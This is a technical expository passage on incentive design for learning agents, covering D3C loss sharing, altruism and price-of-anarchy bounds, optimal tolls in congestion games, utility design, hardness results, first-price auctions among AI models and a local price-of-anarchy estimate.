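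The agents' earlier training also matters. Agents that had trained only alone, and so had not learned to act selfishly towards others, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, though more slowly. Preventing a bad outcome may therefore take less sharing than escaping one.

Reward sharing did not help in the third environment, Externality Mushrooms. Five agents choose among mushrooms that reward the eater, everybody, or everybody except the eater. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats those that reward everybody will gain again when others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent does better with this strategy, but PPO found it only when the researchers added players gradually. Changing the incentives could not fix the poor outcome because it came from a failure of learning.

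### Which outcomes mixing can reach

So far the goal has been the lowest total loss, but a designer may want something else, such as lower emissions or more equal travel times. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (2023), a follow-up to D3C, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, including Gemp, asked which goals agents can reach by mixing their losses. As a test, they picked a target joint strategy in the two-agent example and checked whether any mixing matrix makes it the equilibrium.

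Agent 1 bears A₁₁ of its own loss and 1 − A₂₂ of agent 2's, because agent 2 passes on whatever it does not keep. The terms of agent 1's mixed loss that contain x₁ are

A₁₁x₁² + (1 − A₂₂)(x₁ − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives agent 1's choice, and exchanging the two agents gives agent 2's:

x₁ = (1 − A₂₂) / (A₁₁ + 1 − A₂₂)

x₂ = (1 − A₁₁) / (A₂₂ + 1 − A₁₁).

Each of the two fractions is at most 1/2 exactly when A₁₁ + A₂₂ ≥ 1. Mixing can therefore reach only targets where both actions are at most 1/2 or both are at least 1/2. For example, the target (0.4, 0.2) requires A₁₁ = 0.9 and A₂₂ = 0.4, but no mixing reaches (0.8, 0.2). Agent 1 cooperates more than halfway only if it bears more of agent 2's loss than of its own. Agent 2 then bears more of agent 1's loss than of its own, so it also cooperates more than halfway.

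The formulas also show that any two kept shares that sum to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1, can reach the social optimum (1/2, 1/2), so the split need not be equal. With these shares, agent 1 bears nine tenths of both losses and agent 2 bears one tenth of both, so each agent minimises its own loss by minimising the total. If the shares are real payments, however, agent 1 pays 0.9 and agent 2 only 0.1.

Kwon and colleagues next dropped budget balance and let agents destroy part of a loss or reward, which economists call money burning. Every target in the two-agent example then becomes reachable. To reach (0.8, 0.2), both agents must give agent 2's loss four times the weight of agent 1's. The matrix with rows (0.2, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.2) does this by destroying three quarters of agent 1's loss, and no matrix that reaches this target destroys less of that loss. The outcome is very one-sided, with original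 losses of 1.28 for agent 1 and 0.08 for agent 2.

Because the modified losses no longer add up to the original total, the designer would have to evaluate the outcome with the original losses.

Mixing achieves much less in other games. Kwon and colleagues consider a zero-sum game in which agent 1 has the loss x₁x₂ and agent 2 has −x₁x₂. The equilibrium is (0, 0), but agents that follow their gradients circle it. With budget balance, agent 1's mixed loss is cx₁x₂ and agent 2's is −cx₁x₂, where c = A₁₁ + A₂₂ − 1, so mixing only rescales the game. The agents still move at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, and they drift outwards because their steps have a finite length.

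If the agents can destroy losses, the two coefficients no longer have to cancel, and the agents can move towards the equilibrium. But no fixed matrix works from every starting point, because the direction of the effect depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The matrix would have to change as the agents move.

When all agents have the same loss, mixing only multiplies it by a constant for each agent. This may change how fast they learn but not where the equilibria are, even if part of the loss is also destroyed. Mixing therefore cannot give a new objective to a team that already shares one. The method works only when agents' interests differ but are not completely opposed.

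### Why more altruism can worsen the worst case

Sharing helped the four drivers, but results for whole classes of games point the other way. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, gave each player the cost

(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost,

where α = 0 is complete selfishness and α = 1 complete altruism. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the same as sharing losses equally. The weight on another player's cost relative to one's own is α, so α = (1 − a)/((n − 1)a). The two thresholds for the four drivers correspond to α = 1/6 and α = 3/4.

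The robust price of anarchy is an upper limit on inefficiency that covers more than Nash equilibria. It also applies to the average result of players who keep learning, provided that in the long run none of them would have done better with a single fixed choice. Chen and colleagues show that this limit can rise with altruism:

| Class of games | Limit | Selfish players (α = 0) | Halfway (α = 1/2) | Full altruism (α = 1) |
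|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion games with linear costs | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost-sharing games with n players | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | No limit |

Both limits are exact, since for each value of α some game reaches them.

Altruism does harm in a small cost-sharing game. Ten players each choose between a link that costs 1 and a link that costs 15, and the users of a link split its cost equally. A selfish player always chooses the first link, because a share of it is at most 1 and a share of the second is at least 1.5. The price of anarchy with selfish players is therefore 1.

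Now suppose that all ten players are on the expensive link, and that each keeps part of its own cost and splits the rest equally among the others. A player who leaves lowers its own cost by 0.5, but the other nine must cover its part of the 15 and together pay 1.5 more. If each player keeps a quarter of its own cost or less, the leaver's share of that increase is at least as large as the part of the saving it keeps, so nobody gains by leaving. Everyone using the expensive link is then an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy rises from 1 to 15. Complete averaging does not remove this equilibrium, because a player who leaves alone adds the cost of the second link to the total without reducing the cost of the first.

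The congestion games that reach the limit work similarly. In Chen and colleagues' three-player example, a player that left the bad equilibrium would lower its own cost by α and raise the others' total cost by 1. If it gives the others' costs a weight of α, it is indifferent between leaving and staying, so it stays.

These limits are consistent with the benefit for the four drivers, because the limit for each α describes the worst game for that α, and a different game can be the worst when α changes. In a particular game, sharing may remove a bad equilibrium, as on the road network, or create one, as with the two links. A designer who knows only that a game is a congestion game cannot assume that sharing will improve its worst equilibrium.

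The best equilibrium has a more favourable guarantee. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + α) in linear congestion games, so the bound falls from 2 to 1 as altruism increases. In cost-sharing games the bound also falls to 1, from 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Altruistic players will stay in more outcomes, both good and bad, so where they start affects where they end up. In the example with two links, players who start selfish and gradually share more would already be on the cheap link and have no reason to leave it.

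Altruism does improve the worst case in symmetric singleton congestion games with linear costs, where each player picks exactly one resource from a shared list, as when jobs choose among machines. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that when all players are equally altruistic, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues add the case in which some players are completely altruistic and the rest completely selfish. If half are altruists, the price of anarchy is at most 1.2, compared with 1.14 when everyone has α = 1/2.

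This benefit disappears if the players randomise. Suppose m players each choose at random among m identical machines. This is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, and its expected cost is 2 − 1/m times the optimum. For four players the ratio is 1.75, even if all four care only about the total cost. In valid utility games, another class that Chen and colleagues study, the limit on the price of anarchy is 2 at every level of altruism.

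### Who decides on the sharing

The reverse scheme that Gemp and colleagues tried and dropped can produce the same mixing matrix as D3C, but it lets the agent that bears a loss decide on the sharing, instead of the agent that passes the loss on.

In the one-sided case from the two-agent example, agent 2 bears half of agent 1's loss. In D3C, agent 1 chooses this arrangement and benefits from it, whereas in the reverse scheme agent 2 would have to choose it even though it adds to agent 2's own loss. This may be why the reverse scheme made little progress on the prisoner's dilemma. Gemp and colleagues think it could work in theory, but only if knowing another agent's loss helps an agent reduce its own loss faster than bearing a share of the other's increases it.

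The reverse scheme, in which agents choose which losses to take on, also makes budget balance harder. The agents' shares of each loss must sum to 1, and no agent can ensure that alone. In D3C, an agent only has to make its own row sum to 1.

Gemp and colleagues describe D3C's loss sharing as a trade. The agent that hands over part of its loss gets immediate relief, and the agent that receives it gets information about how its actions affect the other. But they concede that this is not yet a market, because it has no negotiation stage where agents can opt in or out.

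If agents could refuse a transfer, the result in the two-agent example would change. When only one agent hands over part of its loss, the receiver always ends up with an original loss above 1, so it would refuse. It could still accept an uneven exchange. If agent 1 keeps 0.9 of its loss and agent 2 keeps 0.4, their original losses are 0.80 and 0.40, both below the 1 that each has when selfish. If the shared losses are actually transferred, agent 1 bears 0.96 and agent 2 bears 0.24, so both still gain.

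With real payments, which agent needs protection depends on where the zero point of the losses is set. Suppose that each agent receives a reward of 3 minus its loss, so that both earn 2 when selfish. If agent 1 passes on half of its reward, the agents behave as they did when it passed on half of its loss, but agent 1 ends up with 1.28 and agent 2 with 3.17. Agent 2 is now better off than when both were selfish, whereas it was worse off when agent 1 passed on half of its loss.

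In Willis and colleagues' version, agents consent by signing a contract before the game to give away shares of their future rewards. The researchers admit that signing is not always rational. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, so a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign.

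## Minimising the worst case exactly with taxes and designed utilities

In congestion games, a designer can compute the worst case exactly and find the tolls that minimise it, whereas loss sharing does not reliably improve the worst equilibrium. The worst case under these tolls is a standard for judging methods that learn incentives by trial and error.

### Guarantees for a whole class of games

In a congestion game, each agent chooses one of several combinations of resources, such as the roads that make up a route to its destination. The cost of a resource to each user depends only on how many agents use it, and an agent's cost is the sum over the resources it uses. A toll is an extra charge on each user of a resource, and it can vary with the number of users. The total cost excludes tolls, so the price of anarchy measures lost time and not money paid.

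A designer who knows the game can sometimes set a toll that removes all the inefficiency. If the city charges a toll worth 16 minutes for the shortcut, the even split becomes the only equilibrium in which no driver randomises. A driver who switched to the shortcut would save 15 minutes but pay the equivalent of 16. The price of anarchy falls from 1.23 to 1, and nobody pays the toll because nobody uses the shortcut. With loss sharing, each driver had to pass on at least 9/13 of its travel time to get the same result.

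To choose this toll, the city has to know the map and the number of drivers. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) instead look for a rule that sets each road's toll from that road's own cost function. They call such tolls local, and tolls that use any other information global. Because the same rule has to work for every network, they judge it by the highest price of anarchy in any game in the class. A value of 2 means that no equilibrium in any of these games costs more than twice the optimum, though the ratio in a particular game may be much lower.

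### Finding the worst game with a linear program

A class contains infinitely many games, but only three numbers about each resource matter: the number of users u at the worst equilibrium, the number v at the optimum, and the number x of agents who use it in both. Let c(k) be the cost to each of k users, f(k) that cost plus the toll, and g the inverse of the price of anarchy. The method requires, for every possible combination of u, v and x,

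v c(v) − g u c(u) + (u − x) f(u) − (v − x) f(u + 1) ≥ 0.

The first term is the resource's total cost at the optimum, and the second subtracts g times its total cost at equilibrium. The last two terms concern agents each considering a move alone from their equilibrium choice to their optimal one. Of these agents, u − x would leave the resource, where each incurs a cost of f(u) at equilibrium, and v − x would join it, each incurring a cost of f(u + 1). No agent gains by moving alone from an equilibrium, so these two terms sum to at most zero over all resources. Summing the whole inequality over all resources therefore shows that the total cost at the optimum is at least g times the total cost at equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is at most 1/g.

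*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) develops this method for games in which agents create value, and *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) extends it to costs. Both prove that the largest possible g is exact, by constructing a game that reaches the limit.

The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a standard solver can find the largest g. For a given toll, the unknowns are g and a factor that multiplies f, since agents behave the same when everything they pay is multiplied by the same number. To find the best toll, the designer also treats f(1), …, f(n) as unknowns and absorbs the factor into them, which makes n + 1 unknowns for up to n agents. The number of combinations grows with n³, but all except about 2n² are redundant. For 100 agents, that leaves 101 unknowns and about 20,000 constraints, however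 many routes each agent has.

The smallest interesting case has two agents and roads whose cost is proportional to the number of users. Without tolls, the program gives a price of anarchy of 2. In a game that reaches this limit, each agent chooses between a short route of one road and a long route of two roads, one of which is the other agent's short road. Every road takes as many minutes as it has users. If both agents take their long routes, they share no road and each needs 2 minutes. An agent who switched to its short road would share it with the other and still need 2 minutes, so neither switches. If both took their short roads, each would need only 1 minute.

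For the best toll, three of the constraints are decisive:

f(1) ≤ 1

4g ≤ 1 + f(2)

g ≤ 1 + f(1) − f(2).

With f(1) = 1, the other two limits on g meet at f(2) = 1.4, where g = 0.6, and the price of anarchy falls from 2 to 5/3. An agent should pay 1 when it is alone on a road and 1.4 when it shares, so it gets a rebate of 0.6 for sharing. To avoid rebates, a designer can multiply both payments by 5/3. The toll is then 2/3 for a lone user and 1/3 for each of two users.

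Charging less on a busier road helps in the example because the agents stay on their long routes only when sharing a short road looks too expensive. When the charge for sharing falls from 2 to 1.4, they leave those routes. Lowering the charge further would cause crowding. Suppose two agents share a road, at a total cost of 4, and one of them could use another road that costs a lone user 1.4. At f(2) = 1.4, that agent has no reason to move, although moving would lower the total to 2.4. This game also has a ratio of 5/3.

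### What tolls achieve

Paccagnan and colleagues calculated the following limits for larger numbers of agents. In the first row, costs have the form ax + b, where x is the number of users and a and b are non-negative. The later rows also allow higher powers of x.

| Highest power of x | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
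| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |

With costs of the form ax + b, the best local toll lowers the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.012, which is within 1% of what global tolls achieve. A fixed toll, which doesn't depend on current traffic, does nearly as well when costs are polynomials of low degree.

A marginal-cost toll charges each agent for the delay it causes to others. Economists have recommended it for a century, and it works perfectly when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. When individual agents noticeably affect the traffic, it is worse than no toll. In the two-agent example, suppose the roads used only by the long routes take 2 minutes per user, so that a long route takes 3 minutes. Without a toll, an agent on a long route would switch to the short road, which takes 2 minutes when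 shared. The marginal-cost toll adds the equivalent of 1 minute to the short road, because switching would delay the other agent by a minute. Neither agent then gains by switching, so the total can stay at 6 minutes instead of falling to 2.

An agent that pays this toll has the same incentives as a full altruist, so the limit of 3 matches the one Chen and colleagues found for full altruism. More generally, equal loss sharing in a congestion game works like a toll of α times the delay caused to others, where α is again the weight on another's cost relative to one's own. Chen and colleagues' limit rises with α, so no amount of equal sharing improves on 2.5 in the worst case, but local tolls do.

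The best toll for two agents corresponds to α = −0.6. Loss mixing cannot reproduce this toll because the mixing matrix has no negative entries, so it cannot match the toll's worst-case guarantee in this class of games.

### Designed utilities and the sum of the losses

If the agents are robots or programs, a designer can choose their utilities directly. In the resource-allocation games that Paccagnan and colleagues study, k agents who choose a resource of value v produce welfare v w(k), and each receives utility v f(k). The function w describes the task, and the designer chooses f. Since welfare should be high, the papers invert the ratio and report the share of the best possible welfare that every equilibrium is guaranteed to reach.

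In a coverage problem, a resource yields its full value as soon as one agent covers it, and further agents add nothing. The obvious rule splits the value equally among the agents present, and it is the only rule of this form under which utilities always add up to the welfare. By a formula in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018), equal splitting among up to three agents guarantees 3/5 of the best welfare. The best rule gives a lone agent the full value, each of two agents 3/7 of it and each of three 2/7, and it guarantees 7/11, or about 0.636. Two agents on the same resource together receive 6/7 of its value instead of all of it, so each has more reason to look for an uncovered one. As the number of agents grows, the guarantee falls towards 1/2 under equal splitting and towards 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, under the best rule.

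Smoothness, Roughgarden's standard technique for bounding the price of anarchy, cannot show this improvement. It applies only to rules whose utilities add up to no more than the welfare, and Paccagnan and colleagues prove that among these rules, equal splitting always has the best smoothness bound. In coverage problems that bound is 1/2, so a designer who optimised the smoothness bound would choose equal splitting and miss a rule whose true guarantee is 0.632.

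Keeping the sum of the losses fixed makes the bound accurate, but it can exclude the best incentives, as it does in coverage problems. Chandan and colleagues repair the technique by correcting for the difference between the total cost and the sum of the agents' own costs. When the two are equal, the correction vanishes, so the original technique is also exact for the class of congestion games. Paccagnan and Marden show, however, that equal splitting is optimal when each additional agent on a resource adds at least as much value as the one before.

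A simulation also tested whether a better worst-case guarantee improves results in ordinary cases. In each of 100,000 random problems, ten vehicles each chose between two targets and had an 80% chance of hitting the one they chose. Equal splitting guaranteed 0.568 of the best welfare, and the worst equilibrium that occurred reached 0.744. The optimised rule guaranteed 0.688, and its worst equilibrium reached 0.802. Both rules therefore did better than their guarantees, and the rule with the higher guarantee also did better in the simulation.

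### The limit of efficient computation

Even global tolls leave a price of anarchy of 2 for costs of the form ax + b. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) proves that no other intervention computable in polynomial time can guarantee a lower ratio, even if a dispatcher controls every agent.

Their first theorem concerns the dispatcher. Finding the cheapest assignment of agents to resources is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is guaranteed to come within a certain factor of the cheapest. For a cost function c, that factor is the largest value, over whole numbers x, of

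E[P c(P)] / (x c(x)),

where P is a random number of users from a Poisson distribution with mean x, and E denotes the average. The formula reflects how the hard cases work. In a good assignment every resource has exactly x users, but an algorithm that cannot find it does no better than scattering the agents, so that some resources are empty and others crowded. With c(x) = x and one user per resource, the good assignment costs 1 per resource. Scattering also puts one user on each resource on average, but the average of P² is 2. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a factor below 2, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

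The second theorem shows that taxes can get as close to this factor as desired. The designer first solves an easier problem, in which agents can be divided into fractions and each resource's cost is replaced by its Poisson average, and then derives the taxes from the solution. The guarantee also covers agents that keep learning, as long as none of them would have done better in the long run with one fixed choice. For this class of games, the worst case when agents decide for themselves is no worse than under the best efficient central control.

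The factor of 2 comes from resources whose cost is due entirely to congestion. If congestion accounts for at most a tenth of a lone user's cost, the limit is 1.1. Paccagnan and Gairing find that the limit is also close to 1 for standard models of road traffic.

### What the designer has to know

All of these methods require known cost functions. Local tolls require no other information about the network, while the taxes that reach the computational limit also depend on which resources each agent can use. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually has neither a list of resources nor a formula for their costs.

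Cui, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, drop the assumption that costs are known. Their designer announces a tax, waits for traffic to reach an equilibrium, and then observes only how many agents use each resource and what it costs them. They study games with so many agents that each has a negligible effect. In these games the marginal-cost tax is optimal. It equals u c′(u), where u is the load on a resource and c′(u) is the slope of its cost. In Garrido-Merchán's two-road example, this tax doubles the cost of using the congested road, so half of the drivers take the other road and the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1.

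The designer observes costs but not their slopes, so the algorithm estimates each slope by changing the tax on one resource slightly and comparing the loads and costs before and after. It then interpolates the tax linearly between the loads it has measured. When a small change would move no traffic, the algorithm first adjusts the taxes until some agents are indifferent between two routes, so that a further change makes them switch. It also makes every tax rise slightly with the load, which keeps the equilibrium unique and prevents sudden jumps.

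The number of rounds needed grows with βF²/ε, where F is the number of resources, β limits how quickly the slopes can change, and ε is the acceptable excess in total cost. It does not depend on the number of routes, which can be enormous. But with ten resources, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's upper bound is 12,000 rounds, and the traffic has to settle again after every change. The method also does not yet cover games in which a single agent can noticeably affect the outcome, where marginal-cost tolls can do harm.

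### Auctions among AI models

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, 2026) applies the same kind of worst-case analysis to markets in which AI models compete for work. The paper considers a platform that auctions each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and receives a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. A prompt's value to a model is the model's expected reward minus the cost of answering.

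Bidders gain nothing by bidding their full value, so they bid less, which can send a prompt to the wrong model. If one model values a prompt at 10 and bids 6, while another values it at 7 and bids 6.5, the second wins and 3 units of value are lost. At any equilibrium, the auction still achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value. The price of anarchy, defined as the best value divided by the value achieved, is therefore at most 1.58. If the models' values are statistically independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5%).

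Trivedi and colleagues add a bound for markets with close competitors. If the second-highest value is always at least a fraction α of the average highest value, the guarantee is

(1 − 1/e) + α/e,

which is 82% for α = 0.5. Occasional lapses in competition weaken it. If two models reach 90% of the average highest value nine times out of ten, the guarantee falls back to 63%, but with sixteen such models it is 84%.

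They then simulated a market of 110 language models, using recorded scores on more than 30,000 prompts. Their bound guaranteed 79.9% of the best possible value. The auction achieved 99.2%, and still achieved 98.8% when they searched for a bad equilibrium. Sending each type of prompt to the model that was best on average for that type achieved 89.4%. However, an algorithm computed the bids, so the result shows what strategic bidders would do at equilibrium, not how language models bid on their own.

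The platform can also improve the guarantee by entering its own model that always bids its full value. If that model is worth half as much as the best one on average, the guarantee is again 82%. The simulations support the idea that a single strong rival matters most. In a market with one strong general model and three weaker specialists, a bad equilibrium lost 5.1% of the value. Replacing one specialist with a second general model reduced the loss to 0.8%.

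## A local estimate of the price of anarchy for learning agents

A designer who does not know the cost functions cannot compute the worst case exactly, so D3C replaces the price of anarchy with an estimate that covers only the agents' next learning step.

### Why the true ratio is out of reach

To compute ρ, a designer needs the total loss at the worst equilibrium and at the social optimum. Both are hard to find, even with a full description of the game.

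*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has a better equilibrium than one already known. The proof converts logical formulas into two-player games. Each game has an equilibrium in which both players get 0, and it has a better one, in which both get 1, if and only if some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-hard problem. The same games show that it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, so agents that have reached one have no quick general way to find out whether there are others.

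Approximate answers are hard to compute too. In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) scaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and accepted any outcome in which neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. One of the problems they studied was deciding whether a game has such an outcome with a total payoff below a given level. For any ε below 1/8, the time this takes grows faster than any polynomial in the number of strategies. The result assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

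The social optimum of a two-player game is easy to find by searching its payoff table, but the table for 30 agents with two actions each has more than a billion entries. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) notes that maximising total welfare is NP-hard in general, even if the outcome need not be an equilibrium. So unless P = NP, no fast method can lead agents to the social optimum in every game.

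A designer who adjusts incentives during training would also have to solve both problems again after every change to the mixing matrix. Even then, the ratio might not show how to adjust the matrix. For the four drivers, the ratio's slope is zero until each driver passes on a third of its travel time.

### Smooth games

The smoothness technique of Roughgarden bounds the price of anarchy without finding any equilibrium. It starts from an inequality between any two joint strategies x and x*. Let C(x) be the total loss at x. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ > 0 and μ < 1, if

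Σᵢ fᵢ(x*ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(x*) + μ C(x)

for every x and x*. On the left, each agent in turn switches alone to its part of x* while everyone else stays at x, and the sum adds up the losses of the agents that switch. In a smooth game with small λ and μ, the other agents' choices can do only limited harm to an agent that switches.

Now let x be an equilibrium and x* the social optimum. Then

C(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

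≤ Σᵢ fᵢ(x*ᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

≤ λ C(x*) + μ C(x).

The first line is the definition of total loss. The second holds because no agent gains by leaving an equilibrium alone, and the third is the smoothness condition. Moving μC(x) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(x)/C(x*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ). This is true of every equilibrium, so

ρ ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

Congestion games with costs of the form ax + b are smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives the limit of 5/2. To see why, take a road whose cost equals its number of users, with u users at x and v users at x*. An agent that switches to this road shares it with at most u others, so the v agents that use it at x* contribute at most v(u + 1) to the left side. The road's total cost is v² at x* and u² at x. The condition therefore holds if

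v(u + 1) ≤ (5/3)v² + (1/3)u²,

which is true for all non-negative whole numbers. With one user at x* and one or two at x, the two sides are equal.

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once, in the second line, so it still works for agents that are close to equilibrium. If each agent's loss is at most 10% above what it could get by switching, the limit for these congestion games rises from 2.5 to about 2.9. This makes smoothness useful for learning agents, which rarely reach an exact equilibrium.

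A smoothness bound can also help predict whether agents will converge. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, consider games in which a smoothness argument with finite λ and μ proves that every equilibrium is optimal. In such games, agents approach an equilibrium if they use optimistic mirror descent, a learning rule that extrapolates from recent gradients. Ordinary mirror descent can still fail to converge, for instance in two-player zero-sum games. A price of anarchy of 1 therefore does not guarantee that agents using plain gradient descent, as in D3C, will converge.

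Smoothness bounds can be far too pessimistic, and not only in utility design, where Chandan and colleagues had to correct them. In an example adapted from Gemp and colleagues, two agents choose real numbers x₁ and x₂, and each has the loss (x₁ + x₂)² + 1. At every equilibrium x₁ + x₂ = 0, so each loss is 1, the lowest possible, and ρ = 1. The choices x* = (0, 0) and x = (c, −c) both have a total loss of 2, but an agent that switches alone from x to 0 gets a loss of c² + 1. The left side of the smoothness condition is then 2c² + 2, while the right side stays at 2λ + 2μ. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no λ and μ satisfy the condition for every c.

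Finding the best λ and μ for a particular game also takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving a linear program with a constraint for every joint strategy. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint strategies. D3C avoids this computation by applying the smoothness condition to a very small part of the game.

### The price of anarchy of one learning step

Suppose that every agent learns by gradient descent. At the joint strategy x, agent i moves to

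yᵢ = xᵢ − Δt ∇ᵢfᵢ(x),

where Δt is the step size, fᵢ is the loss that agent i currently minimises, after any mixing, and ∇ᵢfᵢ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the agent's own strategy. All agents move at once, which takes the group from x to y along a short line segment.

Gemp and colleagues define the local price of anarchy as the price of anarchy of the game restricted to this segment:

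ρ_local = (highest total loss at any equilibrium of the restricted game) / (lowest total loss on the segment).

In the restricted game, an agent decides only how much of its own step to take. If the step is small, taking all of it lowers the agent's loss most, whatever the others do, so y is the equilibrium. The total loss changes almost in a straight line along such a short segment, so it is lowest at x or at y. To first order in Δt, therefore,

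ρ_local = max(1, C(y)/C(x)).

If the agents' total loss rises by 1% in the next step, the local price of anarchy is 1.01. If the total falls or stays the same, the local price of anarchy is 1.

In the two-agent example of a prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both agents are selfish and currently cooperate to the same degree. With Δt = 0.01, each step cuts their cooperation by 2%:

| Cooperation before the step | Loss of each agent before | Loss of each agent after | ρ_local |
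|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.792 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.523 | 1.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.580 | 0.585 | 1.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.820 | 0.823 | 1.004 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The game's true price of anarchy is 2 in every row, but the local value depends on where the agents are and which way they are moving. At 0.9 they cooperate too much, so selfish learning helps both at first. Once cooperation falls below one half, each step makes both worse off.

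While the total loss is rising, each local ratio is the loss after a step divided by the loss before it. The product of the ratios for all the steps from the optimum at one half to the equilibrium at 0 is 2, the true price of anarchy, because the total loss rises from 1 to 2 over those steps. But agents that start at the equilibrium never take those steps, so their local ratio is always 1.

### A bound that each agent can compute

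An agent would need to know everyone's losses to tell whether the total loss is rising. Gemp and colleagues derive an upper bound on the local ratio, and this bound splits into one estimate per agent. They assume that all losses are positive and that the gradients are Lipschitz, which limits how fast the gradients can change as the strategies change. A linear approximation of each loss (a first-order Taylor expansion) is then accurate for a small enough step.

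The derivation applies the smoothness condition to x and y, with y as the equilibrium and x as the strategy to compare it with:

Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(x) + μ C(y).

On the left, each agent in turn undoes its own step while the others stay at y. The step had length Δt‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖ and went down a slope of ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖, so undoing it costs the agent about Δt‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖². At a cooperation of 0.3 in the two-agent example, the slope is 0.6 and the cost of going back is 0.01 × 0.6² = 0.0036. Substituting this cost into the condition and writing m for 1 − μ gives

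Σᵢ Δt‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² ≤ λ C(x) − m C(y).

This inequality concerns the whole group, but it holds if every agent satisfies its own version,

Δt‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² ≤ λᵢ fᵢ(x) − mᵢ fᵢ(y),

with the same m for all agents. Adding up the individual inequalities and taking the largest λᵢ as λ gives back the condition for the group.

Each agent now looks for the pair λᵢ and mᵢ with the smallest ratio λᵢ/mᵢ, since this ratio is its version of λ/(1 − μ). The ratio must be at least 1, because a price of anarchy cannot be lower, and mᵢ must be positive and no larger than a cap μ̄ chosen by the designer. (The theorem introduces μ̄ as a cap on μ, but in the proof it limits 1 − μ.) Solving the agent's inequality for λᵢ and dividing by mᵢ shows that the smallest ratio for a given mᵢ is

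max(1, fᵢ(y)/fᵢ(x) + Δt‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖²/(mᵢ fᵢ(x))).

The gradient term shrinks as mᵢ grows, so every agent does best by setting mᵢ = μ̄.

It remains to express fᵢ(y)/fᵢ(x) as a rate. Let d/dt denote the rate of change while all agents move along their gradients. Over a short step the loss grows by Δt times its rate of change, so

fᵢ(y)/fᵢ(x) ≈ 1 + Δt (dfᵢ/dt)/fᵢ = 1 + Δt d/dt log fᵢ.

The logarithm appears because its derivative is the rate of growth relative to the current loss. The result is Theorem 1 of the D3C paper. If Δt is small enough, then up to errors of order Δt²,

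ρ_local ≤ maxᵢ { 1 + Δt · ReLU( d/dt log fᵢ + ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖²/(μ̄ fᵢ) ) }.

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the estimate never drops below 1.

The proof has a gap because it checks the inequality only for x and y, while a smooth game must satisfy it for every pair of joint strategies. Gemp and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient for smoothness. A simpler argument proves the theorem. To first order, the local ratio is the larger of C(y)/C(x) and 1, and a ratio of sums never exceeds the largest of the individual ratios. For example, if no agent's loss grows by more than 1%, the total cannot grow by more than 1%. The gradient term is never negative, so including it can only raise the bound.

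The bound is the growth of the fastest-growing individual loss in the next step, plus a margin that shrinks as μ̄ increases. In the two-agent example, at a cooperation of 0.3, growth alone gives 1.008. The bound is 1.009 with μ̄ = 10 and 1.014 with μ̄ = 1. Gemp and colleagues also consider the limit in which μ̄ goes to infinity and the margin disappears.

In that limit, 1 − μ is very large, so μ is very negative. For a whole game, the bound λ/(1 − μ) then approaches the highest total loss at any joint strategy divided by the lowest, whether or not the highest loss occurs at an equilibrium. On the road network without the shortcut, for example, the even split is optimal and no driver wants to leave it, but the limit would be 340/260 ≈ 1.31, because the drivers would need 340 minutes if they all took the same route. Anagnostides and Sandholm call bounds that require unlimited parameters a trivial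 form of smoothness. The main argument for D3C's estimate is therefore that it measures growing losses, and the theory of smooth games supports it much less.

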